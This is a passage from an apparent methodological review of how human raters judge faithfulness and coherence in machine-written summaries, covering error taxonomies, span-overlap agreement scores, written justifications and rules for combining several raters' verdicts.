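This second list has no type for circumstances, so "unanimously" would probably count as a contradiction. Error counts from studies with different taxonomies are therefore hard to compare, even when the raters notice the same errors.

An error can also fit two types on the same list. *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sports report that says player A scored two points, when A scored one and B scored two. The error could be in the number or the name, since changing either one fixes the sentence. The table's entity example can also be made true in two ways, by replacing "an engineer" with "Dana Reeve" or by replacing the distance with the repair bill.

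van Miltenburg and colleagues list several remedies. Raters can mark both types, researchers can split the credit between them or count ambiguous cases separately, or the guidelines can set a fixed order of preference, such as names before numbers. A fixed order should raise agreement most, but only by convention, since nobody can tell from the text which mistake the system made.

### Agreement on the type of error

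Pagnoni and colleagues tested their list on 2,250 summaries that neural models dating from 2015 to 2020 had generated from news articles. Three Mechanical Turk workers read each of the 4,942 sentences in the context of its summary. They decided whether the sentence was factual and, if it wasn't, chose one or more error types. All the workers had scored at least 85% on a qualification test that included every type of error. During the work, the researchers added sentences with planted errors and blocked workers who missed too many.

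Agreement between workers (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.58 on whether a sentence was factual and 0.39 on the type of error. The second figure covers only sentences that all three workers had judged not factual, presumably the clearest cases. A rough calculation from the overall mix of error types suggests that two workers named the same type for about half of these sentences.

Some of this disagreement was about the type of error, and some was about whether there was an error at all. When two workers chose a coreference error and the third disagreed, the third answered "no error" 70% of the time. Typically, the summary said "he" or "she" without first mentioning anyone the pronoun could refer to. A worker who had just read the article knew who was meant and didn't notice the omission, even though the instructions described this case.

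Workers also tended to confuse relation and circumstance errors with information from outside the article. If a summary says that Harwick's council voted on Tuesday *evening*, one rater may mark a wrong detail about time and another an invented fact. A sentence in the guidelines could settle which label applies. Overlooked pronouns are harder to fix, because the instructions already warned about them and workers still missed them.

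Tang and colleagues report much higher agreement on error types, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78. That is well above their raters' agreement on whether a sentence was faithful at all. But the people who named the errors had a much easier job, so the gap doesn't show that errors are easier to name than to notice. They were professional linguists who had helped write the taxonomy, and they all labelled the same sentences in four pilot rounds. They used the first two rounds to settle the list of types and the other two to bring their labels closer together, and the 0.78 comes from the last round.

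The linguists also worked only on sentences that earlier raters had judged unfaithful, and each sentence came with a written explanation of the error. They consulted the source only when the explanation wasn't enough. One explanation begins, "It is the opinion of Trippler, and not a fact", which leaves little doubt about the type of error.

The 0.78 therefore shows that trained linguists can sort explanations consistently, but not that people who have only a summary and its source would choose the same types. The arrangement is still worth copying because raters can describe errors in their own words without learning a taxonomy, and a small trained team can then classify the descriptions. It helps that two raters who flagged the same sentence in this study almost always gave equivalent explanations.

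### How to score overlapping highlights

Cohen's kappa requires a fixed set of items that both raters judge. Highlighting has no such set, because each rater decides how many marks to make and where they start and end. If one rater highlights "unanimously" and the other highlights "voted unanimously", counting only identical marks would treat this as a complete disagreement, even though both raters found the same error.

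Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, use a score with partial credit:

precision = the average share of each of rater A's marks that B also highlighted

recall = the average share of each of rater B's marks that A also highlighted

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose A highlights "unanimously" and B highlights "voted unanimously". All 11 of A's characters lie inside B's highlight, so precision is 1. They cover 11 of the 17 characters in B's highlight, so recall is 0.65 and F1 is 0.79. If B also highlights "because", which A did not highlight, recall falls to the average of 0.65 and 0, or 0.32, and F1 falls to 0.49.

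This is the *soft* version of the score, which ignores error types. The *hard* version counts an overlap only if the raters also chose the same error type. The result depends heavily on the rule, as the original pair of marks shows.

| Scoring rule | Agreement between "unanimously" and "voted unanimously" |
|---|---|
| The marks have to be identical | 0 |
| Overlap in characters, and the types have to match (here they don't) | 0 |
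| Overlap in words | 0.67 |
| Overlap in characters | 0.79 |
| Both raters flagged the same sentence | 1 |

The choice of text unit matters just as much for automatic judges. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) compared error marks from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with human marks in six existing collections. The model's F1 was 0.50 on pieces of text about the size of a word, and 0.69 when the test was only whether it had flagged the right sentences.

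F1 doesn't correct for chance overlap, which is common with long marks, and it ignores texts in which neither rater highlights anything. Kasner and colleagues therefore also report gamma, a relative of Krippendorff's alpha. Gamma pairs up the two raters' marks as well as possible, penalizes differences in position and type, and corrects for chance. It is undefined when either rater highlights nothing, so they score those texts separately, as 1 / (1 + the number of marks the other rater made). Two raters who both leave a text unmarked get 1. If one leaves it unmarked and the other makes two marks, they get 1/3. This score is more important for current systems than for older ones, because a good summary should have no marks.

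### Coherence errors in long summaries

*SNAC* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared agreement on larger and smaller pieces of text. Raters looked for coherence errors in book and film summaries of about 35 to 40 sentences, generated by models based on GPT-3 and BART. They read each summary in segments of two to four sentences, highlighted each error and chose its type. Three of the researchers rated ten summaries as experts. Eleven crowd workers rated another 150, with three workers per summary. The team had selected these workers with a qualification task and given them individual feedback.

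| What the raters had to agree on | Alpha, experts | Alpha, crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a segment has a coherence error | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Whether a sentence has one | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Which words introduce a character without explanation | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Which words make an abrupt change of scene | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Which words refer to an event or object the reader hasn't heard of | 0.25 | 0.10 |
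| Which words contradict another part of the summary | 0.18 | 0.13 |

High agreement on segments can hide a lot of disagreement about individual errors. The three experts made about 700 marks in 177 segments, or roughly four per segment combined, so they could easily agree that a segment was flawed while thinking of different flaws.

Unexplained characters are the exception, probably because a new name is easy to spot and has obvious boundaries. For missing references and contradictions, small differences in the boundaries lowered agreement, so the researchers also calculated it after merging overlapping marks. The experts' alpha rose from 0.25 to 0.39 for missing references and from 0.18 to 0.29 for contradictions. Even then, a second expert had highlighted only 39% of the words that at least one expert had marked as a missing reference. Among crowd workers the share was 23%. Most of the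 disagreement was therefore about whether there was an error rather than where it ended.

The results for scene changes support the same conclusion. The researchers told raters to highlight whole sentences for this type, which should have removed most boundary problems, but the crowd workers' alpha was still only 0.30.

When only one rater marked an error, the mark was often correct. In a summary of a Thomas Hardy novel, Bathsheba decides to manage "the farm", although the summary hasn't mentioned that she has one. Only one rater highlighted this, and the researchers agreed that it was an error. They found that raters missed many errors but seldom marked false ones, so they kept every rater's marks in the final dataset.

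### Summaries by recent models

Single marks aren't always trustworthy. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked 124 crowd workers to highlight errors in 496 short hotel blurbs written by a large language model. The workers labeled each error as one of three types: information that contradicts the hotel's description, information that isn't in it, and information that the blurb takes out of context. Two workers rated each blurb.

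| | F1, overlap only | F1, type has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Longer hotel descriptions | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Shorter hotel descriptions | 0.28 | 0.11 |

Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks. In-house experts checked 60 of the workers' error marks and found no error in 32. The researchers suspect that when workers couldn't quickly find a fact in the description, they marked it as an error. False marks were a bigger problem with the longer descriptions, yet agreement was slightly higher there, possibly because two workers who both fail to find the same fact will both highlight it.

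Careful raters disagree too. Seven of the researchers behind *LLMs as Span Annotators* highlighted errors in the same 12 short texts, which language models had written from data on topics such as weather and football. The researchers had written the guidelines and chose from six error types. Their average F1 was 0.44, and gamma was 0.40. When they later recruited crowd workers, they required an F1 above 0.5 against their own marks on five selected texts, which was higher than their average F1 with each other. Of 230 candidates, 50 passed.

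Kasner and colleagues then checked 108 of the hired workers' marks. They judged 49 to be correct, 31 to be incorrect, and 17 to point to a real problem but give it the wrong type. The rest were partly correct or impossible to decide. About a quarter of the marks that pointed to a real problem therefore had the wrong type.

Agreement also falls when researchers add a category for doubtful cases. In *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), 11 raters highlighted unsupported content in summaries by ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. Raters labelled each highlighted passage "unwanted", "benign" (unsupported by the source, but acceptable because common knowledge or logic supports it) or "questionable". Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 for separating unwanted content from benign or fully supported content, and 0.58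 with "questionable" as a third category.

Both figures measure agreement after the raters had discussed their disagreements. In the first round, agreement was sometimes as low as 0. Bao and colleagues also reduced each rater's marks on a summary to the single worst label before calculating alpha, so the figures can't show whether the raters highlighted the same words.

Two studies report much higher agreement on error types, but under easier conditions. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), Cohen's kappa averaged 0.83 across languages for question-answering texts and dialogue summaries. The raters saw each original text next to a version edited to contain an error, so they could find the error by comparing the two. In *LongNovel* (2026), a study of novel summaries, kappa ranged from 0.82 for errors about time to 1.00 for several other types, including wrong numbers. Its two raters were language-processing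 researchers who had also done the revisions for the dataset, so they probably knew the material unusually well.

Translation researchers have used error marking for longer, and their results are closer to those for ordinary summaries. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports an F1 of at most 0.51 for the overlap between separate rounds of human marks on the same translations. Agreement was higher for common error types than for rare ones.

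### Using types to diagnose a system

Unreliable labels for error types can mislead developers about which errors to work on first. Pagnoni and colleagues found coreference errors in about a third of BART's faulty summaries on one news dataset, more than any other type. The true share may be higher, because they counted an error only if most workers saw one, and workers often overlooked missing antecedents. A comparison of relation errors with out-of-article errors is less reliable, because workers often confused the two.

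The problem is worse with current models because they make fewer errors. Ding and colleagues found that 6% of leading models' sentences were unfaithful. At that rate, 1,000 sentences would contain about 60 errors, an average of fewer than nine for each of seven types. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, as in the check of crowd workers' marks above, 15 errors would be mislabeled, enough to change which type is most common. With so few errors, a team would do better to merge the types that raters confuse, unless developers would fix those types in different ways.

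van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for each type, along with a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often one rater's choice of each type met each possible choice by another. One overall kappa would have hidden the difference between unexplained characters and missing references in the book summaries.

### Using marks to check a rating

Marks help researchers check ratings even when raters disagree about their exact length. If two raters fail the pool summary, researchers can see whether both objected to "unanimously" or one objected to "because", then decide whether each objection is valid under the guidelines. The soft score suits this purpose better than the hard one, since it doesn't matter here what the raters call the error.

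The number of errors a rater marks is a poor substitute for an overall rating. Goyal and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.33 between the number of errors crowd workers marked and the overall coherence scores the same workers gave. Language errors such as bad grammar lowered the scores more than coherence errors did, and abrupt scene changes hardly affected the scores.

It's less clear whether follow-up questions make the original yes/no judgment more reliable. Pagnoni and colleagues think they do, because the majority verdict of their three workers agreed with an expert's at a kappa of 0.86, compared with 0.65 in an earlier study by another team. But their workers had also passed a test, worked under continuous checks and judged single sentences. The study had no group that answered only the yes/no question, so any of these conditions could explain the higher kappa.

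Marks can also sway the person who settles a disagreement. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), human adjudicators chose between labels from people and labels from language models. They mostly sided with the models, especially when the models' labels came with detailed reasons and highlighted the disputed words. The models may have been right more often, but a specific objection is also more persuasive than a bare label. Adjudicators should therefore see equally detailed marks from both people and models, or judge the summary before seeing either.

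## Do written justifications raise agreement?

A highlight on "unanimously" shows where a rater saw an error in the Harwick pool summary, but not what the rater thought was wrong. Many protocols therefore require a *justification*, either a sentence or two in the rater's own words or an excerpt copied from the source. Here a rater could write "the vote was 5–4" or paste the sentence with the vote count.

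Requiring a written justification may help partly by changing how raters decide. A rater who must paste evidence before passing a summary will go back to the source and may notice an error they had missed. A rater who wants to fail it on a vague impression has to find an actual error. Clicking at random also becomes less attractive, because inventing a plausible reason can take as much work as rating the summary properly.

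Other benefits come later, and only if somebody reads the justifications. Suppose a rater marks the summary unfaithful and writes "doesn't say when the free bus stops", which is a complaint about completeness. A trainer can explain how completeness differs from faithfulness, and a reviewer can cancel the mark, but neither changes the rater's first answer. Agreement between first ratings improves only when the rater goes on to rate new summaries after getting the feedback.

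A team that collects justifications but never reads them can therefore expect only the first kind of benefit. It also matters whether a published agreement figure was calculated before or after someone used the justifications to correct the ratings.

### Reasons from professional raters

In *TOFUEVAL*, the study of interview and council-meeting summaries, Tang and colleagues asked raters to explain in their own words why they marked a sentence unfaithful, but not why they passed one. The same raters also judged, without giving written reasons, whether the summary's topic was central to the dialogue and how closely the summary kept to that topic on a scale of 1 to 5 (the study's version of relevance).

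These professional raters started with a practice session, then did pilot rounds in which two people did each task. After each round, the researchers compared the answers, gave each rater feedback and revised the guidelines. They began the main study once agreement had levelled off. They report that kappa for the three questions "increased from 0.1 to 0.3" with the additional training. This probably means that kappa rose from about 0.1 to about 0.3, but it could also mean gains of between 0.1 and 0.3.

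| Question | Written reason | Cohen's kappa, interviews | Cohen's kappa, meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| How central is the topic? | None | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Is the sentence faithful? | For "unfaithful" only | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Does the summary keep to the topic? | None | 0.25 | 0.37 |

Tang and colleagues found agreement on faithfulness relatively easy to improve, because the written explanations showed whether a rater's reasoning or the guidelines were at fault. Agreement on relevance remained difficult to improve, even after several rounds of feedback and merging its five scores into two. The topic question required no explanations and ended with the highest agreement, so these results are not clear evidence that written reasons raise agreement.

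Relevance was also at a disadvantage because it leaves more room for taste. Most summaries did well on it, with system averages from 0.76 to 0.91 out of 1, and that tends to lower kappa. The raters also gave some reasons, because after each pilot round the researchers asked for their thoughts on the relevance scores and topic labels that had caused the most disagreement. The comparison is therefore between writing a reason with every failing mark and giving reasons afterwards for selected examples.

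The rise in agreement during training can't be attributed to the written reasons alone either, because raters also got practice, personal feedback and clearer guidelines at the same time. To isolate the effect of the written reasons, the team could have given an explanation box to only half of the raters and trained both halves in the same way, with feedback based only on their answers.

Some raters failed sentences merely for being off topic or because the summary was incomplete. They had to write these reasons down, and doing so evidently didn't make them reconsider. A rater who misunderstands the question can sincerely justify a wrong answer, so requiring a reason works better against carelessness than against misunderstanding.

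### What the review could and couldn't correct

After collecting all the ratings, Tang and colleagues read the explanations and removed the false alarms. They couldn't see which system had written each summary, they discussed the difficult cases, and another reviewer checked every decision. The kappas of 0.42 and 0.34 measure agreement between the raters' own answers before this review, so the published labels are probably better than those figures suggest.

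The review could catch sentences that raters had wrongly flagged, but not errors they had missed, because a sentence that passed had no explanation to prompt a second look. Most of the dataset had only one rater, so no second rater could catch a missed error there either. This matters because two raters who flagged the same sentence gave matching explanations over 95% of the time, so nearly all of the disagreement was about whether to flag a sentence.

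Checking only the flagged sentences takes much less work than checking every sentence. If raters flag 80 sentences in 1,000, a reviewer reads 80 short explanations and can often decide from the explanation alone. Checking each of the other 920 would mean searching the source. A team that plans such a review should therefore tell its raters to flag doubtful sentences, because the reviewer can remove false alarms but won't see errors that raters didn't flag.

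Tang and colleagues also directly compared asking and not asking for reasons, but with language models as judges. Six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (June 2023 versions), judged the same summary sentences three times with a plain yes/no question and three times with a request for a brief reason after the answer. The request made the models less consistent with themselves in 11 of 12 comparisons. For GPT-3.5, kappa between its own runs fell from 0.57 to 0.44 on the interviews, while GPT-4 barely changed. Accuracy didn't improve. The models gave their answer before the reason, so the reason couldn't change the answer, whereas a person can reconsider while looking for a reason. A reason attached to an answer therefore hasn't necessarily influenced it, but the result is a poor guide to how people behave and is dated for language models.

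### A controlled test on web pages

*Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) tested justifications in a controlled comparison with human raters, but on a different task. Each worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a search request, a description of what the searcher wanted and a web page, and rated the page on a four-point scale from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". Relevance here means whether the page suits the search, not whether a summary selects the important content. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) analyses the same experiment more fully.

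The researchers compared three designs. In the standard design, workers only rated a page. In the rationale design, they also pasted two or three sentences from the page to support their rating. In the two-stage design, one worker gave a rating and an excerpt. Four reviewers then saw both, confirmed or changed the rating, and explained why in their own words.

For each design, the team collected five ratings for each of 700 pages, which came to over 10,000 ratings across all the designs. In every design, the team let anyone take part, used no test questions and paid five cents per rating. It measured accuracy by comparing the ratings with existing expert judgments of the same pages.

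| | Standard | Rationale | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa, two categories | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Fleiss' kappa, three categories | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy, two categories | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| Accuracy, three categories | 47% | 64% | 75% |
| Time per rating, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds | 26 seconds (review) |

(The accuracy figures are for one worker in the first two designs, and for one worker plus one reviewer in the two-stage design.)

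The researchers did not use the excerpts to correct ratings or to calculate the figures for the rationale design, so the improvement must have come from how the workers made their decisions or from which workers did the job.

The two-stage kappa isn't comparable with the other two. All the reviewers of a page had seen the same rating and the same excerpt, so they could agree simply by accepting them. They did more than that, however. In every 100 cases, the first worker was wrong about 22 times. Reviewers corrected 18 of these errors and spoiled none of the 78 correct ratings. (The 85% in the table is lower because the team counted a page as not relevant whenever worker and reviewer disagreed, which throws away some of the corrections.)

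An excerpt can help a reviewer spot a mistaken rating. One worker rated a page "definitely not relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, but pasted a passage about rescue dogs that needed a new home. The reviewer changed the rating to "definitely relevant". The worker had probably clicked the wrong answer, which nobody could have seen from the rating alone.

### How far to trust the gain

The times in the table cover only workers who had completed at least 20 jobs. These workers were 8% of the total and did about half of the work. Newcomers took longer under both designs at first, and their times fell more slowly when they had to find excerpts. Kutlu and colleagues also cite an earlier project in which one researcher and two students marked the words that justified their ratings of film reviews. Marking the words doubled the time. Finding excerpts added almost no time on web pages, probably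 because the task was short and repetitive and needed only one excerpt per item.

Equal pay may also have affected the comparison because, as Kutlu and colleagues point out, workers who expected the rationale design to take longer could have avoided it, abandoned it or rushed. If mainly careless people left, accuracy could have risen without anyone becoming more careful. The researchers checked whether experienced workers had done more of the work in the rationale design, using the 43% of the data that survived a later loss. Experienced workers did similar shares of the work in the two designs, 75% and 78%. Accuracy was higher with excerpts in both groups, rising from 61.5% to 74.7% for inexperienced workers and from 63% to 78.5% for experienced ones. Experience therefore doesn't explain the gain, but the departure of careless workers still might, since experienced workers can be careless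 too. A team that hires strangers online benefits in either case, but a team with three trained employees benefits only if asking for excerpts makes raters more careful.

The published figures also don't fit together well. In the standard design, single workers were right 65% of the time, but the majority of five was right on 84% of pages. This is possible only if many of the votes were close, which means low agreement. With simple majority voting between two categories, these accuracies allow a kappa of at most 0.43, well below the published 0.61. In the rationale design, accuracies of 80% for single workers and 92% for the majority allow a kappa of at most 0.64, but the published value is 0.79. The team voted on the four-point scale before merging the categories, which loosens these limits somewhat, and the figures may also come from slightly different calculations. Results with excerpts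 were better on every measure, so the excerpts probably did help, but the size of the gain is less certain.

The evidence for free-text reasons is weaker. Kutlu and colleagues describe an image-labelling study from 2017 in which asking for written reasons did not raise accuracy by itself. In another study, from 2016, workers justified their answers, then saw an argument for the opposite answer and could change their minds. This usually raised accuracy, but buying more ratings with the same money raised it further. Raters can write a free-text reason such as "seems fine to me" without rereading the text, whereas they have to go back to it to find an excerpt, and a computer can check that the excerpt appears there.

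### From web pages to summaries

The web-page result should apply best to cheap, unscreened rating of summaries. The workers in that study had passed no test and received no training, and the standard design left a lot of room for improvement. Tang and colleagues employed professionals who had been through several rounds of feedback, so written reasons had less carelessness to prevent. Their kappas were still far lower than those for web pages with excerpts, which suggests that the difficulty of the question matters more than whether raters must justify their answers.

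Faithfulness also takes more evidence to establish than relevance. One good passage is enough to show that a page is relevant to a search, but a summary is faithful only if the source supports everything in it. A rater could paste the sentence about the £2.1 million roof, which supports half of the pool summary, and still miss the false "unanimously". It therefore makes sense to ask raters judging faithfulness for an excerpt for each sentence or small unit, rather than one for the whole summary.

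Asking raters to copy the relevant passage need not double the time, since a rater who checks a claim properly has to find the passage anyway. If copying adds ten seconds per unit, a 24-unit summary that took Krishna and colleagues' raters about 16 minutes would take about 20. Copying would add more time for claims that combine facts from several parts of a long source.

An excerpt can show that a page is relevant but not that it is irrelevant, because the rest of the page might still contain something useful. The workers rating web pages had to paste something even for pages they rejected, and many chose a passage that showed what the page was about. One worker, rating a page for somebody looking for a radio programme's website, pasted an advertisement for Adobe's Flash Player. Others wrote "N/A".

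Faithfulness has the same asymmetry. The source sentence "voted 5–4" proves that "unanimously" is wrong, but if the summary had included an invented residents' petition, no sentence in the source would prove that the petition was invented, so a rater would need another way to justify marking it as an error. Kutlu and colleagues mention a project that gave raters a list of ready-made reasons for rejecting a page and a free-text box for anything else. A form for summaries could offer "this passage contradicts it" and "nothing in the source supports it" as reasons.

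Excerpts also let researchers compare the evidence behind different ratings. When McDonnell and colleagues dropped ratings whose excerpts shared little text with those of other workers, two-category accuracy for five workers rose from 92% to 96%. In a follow-up study that Kutlu and colleagues cite, the same filtering lowered accuracy. It would be risky for summaries because it could remove the only rater who found the error, for example if four raters paste the sentence about the roof and the fifth pastes the vote count.

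### Using reasons to put scores on one scale

Raters who notice the same fault may still score it differently if they disagree about how much it matters. For example, two raters judging the completeness of the pool summary might both write "leaves out the closing date", but one might give it 4 out of 5 and the other 2.

A language model can use written reasons to separate these two kinds of disagreement. It reads each score with its explanation and assigns a new score using a fixed rubric, such as one that takes off a point for each missing date. Both raters' scores then become 4. The researchers can write or change the rubric after the rating has ended, so they could later decide that a closing date counts as a key point and rescore everything without hiring the raters again.

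The method can use only what raters have written down. If a third rater overlooks the missing date, gives the summary 5 and writes "covers everything", the model cannot take the omission into account. The model may also produce a better score when a rater writes less, because a list of four complaints suggests a worse summary than a single complaint does, even when both raters saw the same four faults.

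Higher agreement after rescoring also needs careful interpretation, because part of it comes from one model applying one rubric to everybody, just as three raters agree more if a supervisor converts their notes into scores. As with a second round of discussion, researchers should publish the original scores too. They should also check a sample of the new scores against scores from people who have read the source and used the same rubric.

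### A high figure without a comparison group

Studies of current systems often require justifications and then report high agreement. In *Controlled Attribute-Specific Summarization of Interrogative Dialogues* (Bhardwaj, Arora and Akhtar, 2026), thirty graduate-level volunteers rated summaries of conversations between an interrogator and a witness. The summaries came from GPT-4o and from methods that make a language model plan or revise its work, including the researchers' own. Each volunteer scored 45 summaries from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, without knowing which system had written each one, and had to justify the scores briefly. The researchers required this "to ensure reliability" and report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.91.

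All thirty volunteers had to write justifications, so the study can't show what agreement would have been without them. The volunteers were also well educated, fluent in English and from computer science and computational linguistics, any of which could have raised agreement. Nguyen and colleagues set a 50-character minimum and reached a final alpha of 0.784, but that result doesn't show whether justifications raised agreement either.

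The 0.91 is less impressive than it looks because so many raters contributed to it. If all thirty volunteers had scored the same summaries with equal variance, an average correlation of 0.25 between pairs of volunteers would produce it. Volunteers would then agree only weakly about any single summary, even though the average of their thirty scores would be quite stable.

Bhardwaj and colleagues describe the 0.91 figure as consistency "across evaluators and attributes", so it may partly reflect how closely scores on the five dimensions correlate. If the calculation treats the dimensions like questions on a test, 0.91 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.67 between them. Volunteers could produce that correlation by scoring all five dimensions from one overall impression of each summary, even if they disagreed with each other about which summaries were good.

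The team could have tested whether justifications raise agreement by randomly excusing fifteen of the thirty volunteers from writing them and reporting Krippendorff's alpha for each dimension in both groups. This would have required no more volunteers.

### When only a failing mark needs a reason

If raters must write a reason only when they mark a sentence "unfaithful", failing a sentence takes more work than passing it. Raters soon learn this, and those who are tired or paid per item may start to accept doubtful sentences. People filling in long questionnaires have a similar incentive to answer "no" when every "yes" leads to another page of questions.

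In the web-page task, Kutlu and colleagues could have dropped the excerpt for pages rated "not relevant", where it was often uninformative. They required one for every rating because they worried that workers would otherwise choose "not relevant" more often to save effort. No group had to justify only one of the two answers, so the experiment can't show how large this effect would have been.

Agreement figures may not reveal the problem. In an invented example, two raters independently judge 1,000 summary sentences, of which 60 are unfaithful, about the rate that Ding and colleagues found for leading models. With no text box, each rater catches 80% of the unfaithful sentences and wrongly flags 3% of the faithful ones. With a text box after each fail, they stop flagging sentences they are unsure about, so each catches only 60% of the unfaithful sentences but wrongly flags just 0.2% of the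 faithful ones.

| | No reason required | Reason required for a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Errors each rater catches, out of 60 | 48 | 36 |
| False alarms by each rater | 28 | 2 |
| Percent agreement | 93% | 97% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Both measures of agreement improve, although each rater now misses twice as many errors. Overall accuracy also rises, from 96% to 97%, because the false alarms have nearly disappeared. This might be enough for a team that only wants to label most sentences correctly. The first column is better for finding errors, because a reviewer could remove its 28 false alarms but couldn't recover the 12 additional errors that each rater misses in the second.

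Whether real raters behave like this depends on who they are and how they are paid. In *TOFUEVAL*, raters had to justify only the sentences they failed, but they were paid by the hour, so the extra writing didn't lower their pay. They raised so many false alarms that the researchers had to remove them afterwards, which suggests that the extra writing didn't stop these raters from flagging too much. They may still have passed some doubtful sentences to save effort, but we can't tell without a comparison group that could fail a sentence without having to justify it.

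### Asking for evidence after a pass

The obvious remedy is to require equal work for a pass and a fail. For a pass, the rater selects the source passage that supports the summary sentence. For a fail, the rater selects the passage that contradicts it or reports that the source contains no support for it. This also lets reviewers check passes. If a rater passes "the council voted unanimously" and selects a source sentence that reports a 5–4 vote, a reviewer can see the mistake in seconds.

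A form can also make it too easy to fail a sentence. If a pass requires the rater to supply a passage and a fail requires only a click on "nothing in the source supports it", a rater who can't find the passage quickly has an incentive to fail the sentence. Schmidtová and colleagues suspected something similar when their crowd workers highlighted correct facts about hotels as errors. To reduce this incentive, the form could ask raters who report missing support to name the search terms they tried or select the closest passage.

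Giving evidence for every pass takes raters a lot of time when nearly all sentences are faithful. At a 6% error rate, 94 out of every 100 justifications would only confirm that a sentence is faithful. A team could instead ask for evidence after a random fifth of all answers, pass or fail, and reveal the request only once the answer is final. Passes and fails would then be equally likely to lead to extra work. The drawback is that the team would get no explanation for four fifths of the failures, the answers it most wants to understand.

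A team can still collect explanations if it separates them from the rating. Raters first answer the yes/no question for a whole batch, with no text boxes. The team then collects reasons for the flagged sentences, either from other people or from the same raters as separately paid work. This way, flagging a sentence doesn't create unpaid work for the rater. The drawback is that having to write a reason can prompt raters to look again before they decide, and this arrangement removes that prompt. If the same raters write the reasons, the team should let them change answers they can no longer defend and keep a record of both versions.

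Teams that keep the one-sided rule can watch for its effects by planting a few sentences with known errors throughout the work and checking whether raters catch fewer of them over time. A falling failure rate on ordinary summaries is a weaker warning, because the summaries may have improved. It is more worrying if the same rater flags fewer planted errors than before when they must give a reason, but just as many when they don't have to.

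The same approach would work as a full experiment. Researchers could randomly assign raters to give no reasons, reasons for fails only, or evidence for both passes and fails, and have all of them judge the same summaries, some with known errors. They would have to pay all raters by the hour, or pay each group for the time its version takes, and count dropouts. Besides agreement, they should report how many errors each group caught and how many false alarms it raised, since the invented example above would look like a success if they reported only kappa.

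## How many raters are needed, and how are their ratings combined?

When several people rate the same summary, researchers usually have to combine their ratings into one score or verdict. The rule they use determines how much a lone objection counts and affects how many raters the study needs.

### Mean, median and majority vote

Suppose three raters score the Harwick pool summary 5, 5 and 2 for faithfulness, and only the third has noticed the false "unanimously". The mean is 4 and the median, or middle score, is 5. If the raters had answered yes or no instead, the summary would have passed by two votes to one. Using the median or a majority vote limits the effect of a rater clicking the wrong score, but here the result doesn't reflect the objection of the only rater who found the error. That rater's score does lower the mean, but three raters who all saw a minor flaw could also produce a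 mean of 4.

Researchers can also keep the share of raters who gave each answer, such as two thirds "pass" and one third "fail". *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) calls this a soft label. Soft labels suit questions of taste such as relevance. For faithfulness, researchers still have to decide how many "fail" answers are enough to fail a summary.

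### When one objection is enough

Raters easily overlook errors when the source is long, so if two raters pass a sentence and one fails it, the two passes are weak evidence that the sentence is sound. Suppose three raters work independently, and each catches 40% of real errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound sentences. The last two columns apply these rates to 1,000 sentences with 60 errors, which is about the error rate Ding and colleagues found for leading models.

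| A sentence fails if | Errors caught | False alarms | Errors caught, out of 60 | False alarms, out of 940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only rater objects | 40% | 10% | 24 | 94 |
| All three raters object | 6% | 0.1% | 4 | 1 |
| At least two of three object | 35% | 3% | 21 | 26 |
| Any of the three objects | 78% | 27% | 47 | 255 |

Suppose three raters each have a 40% chance of noticing an error, independently of one another. A majority vote catches the error if exactly two raters notice it (3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.288) or all three do (0.4³ = 0.064), for a total of 35%. If one objection is enough, the team misses the error only when all three raters do, so it catches 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, of errors.

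The majority of three catches fewer errors than one rater alone, because each rater is more likely to miss an error than to see it. Adding raters makes this worse, and a majority of 11 such raters would catch only 25% of errors. The majority of three does remove most false alarms, reducing them from 94 to 26. If each rater caught 70% of errors, a majority of three would catch 78%. Majority voting therefore helps to find errors only when a typical rater is more likely to see an error than to miss it.

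If one rater's objection is enough to flag a sentence, false alarms outnumber real errors by five to one. This rule therefore works best as a first stage, followed by an adjudicator who checks the 302 flagged sentences instead of all 1,000.

### When raters miss the same errors

These figures are based on the assumption that one rater's chance of catching an error doesn't depend on whether the others caught it, but some errors are harder to spot than others.

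Suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each of three raters catches 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each rater then catches 40% overall. If one objection is enough to flag an error, the three together catch 97% of the easy errors but only 27% of the hard ones. That is 62% in total, compared with 78% if all errors were equally hard to catch. A majority vote catches 41% instead of 35%. If all three raters always caught the same errors, every rule would catch 40%, and the second and third raters would add nothing.

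Extra raters also help less when some errors are harder to spot than others. If all errors were equally hard to spot, ten independent raters would catch 99% of errors between them. With a mix of easy and hard errors, that falls to 83%. If each rater wrongly flags 10% of sound sentences, the ten would wrongly flag 65% of sound sentences between them.

High agreement between raters can mean that they miss the same errors. If two raters miss errors independently, they give the same verdict on 52% of the sentences that contain an error. If some errors are easy to find and others are hard, they agree on 70% of those sentences but find fewer errors between them. Planting errors of varying difficulty would show which kinds all the raters miss. A team can also have raters search the source in different ways, so that one faulty search tool doesn't mislead everyone.

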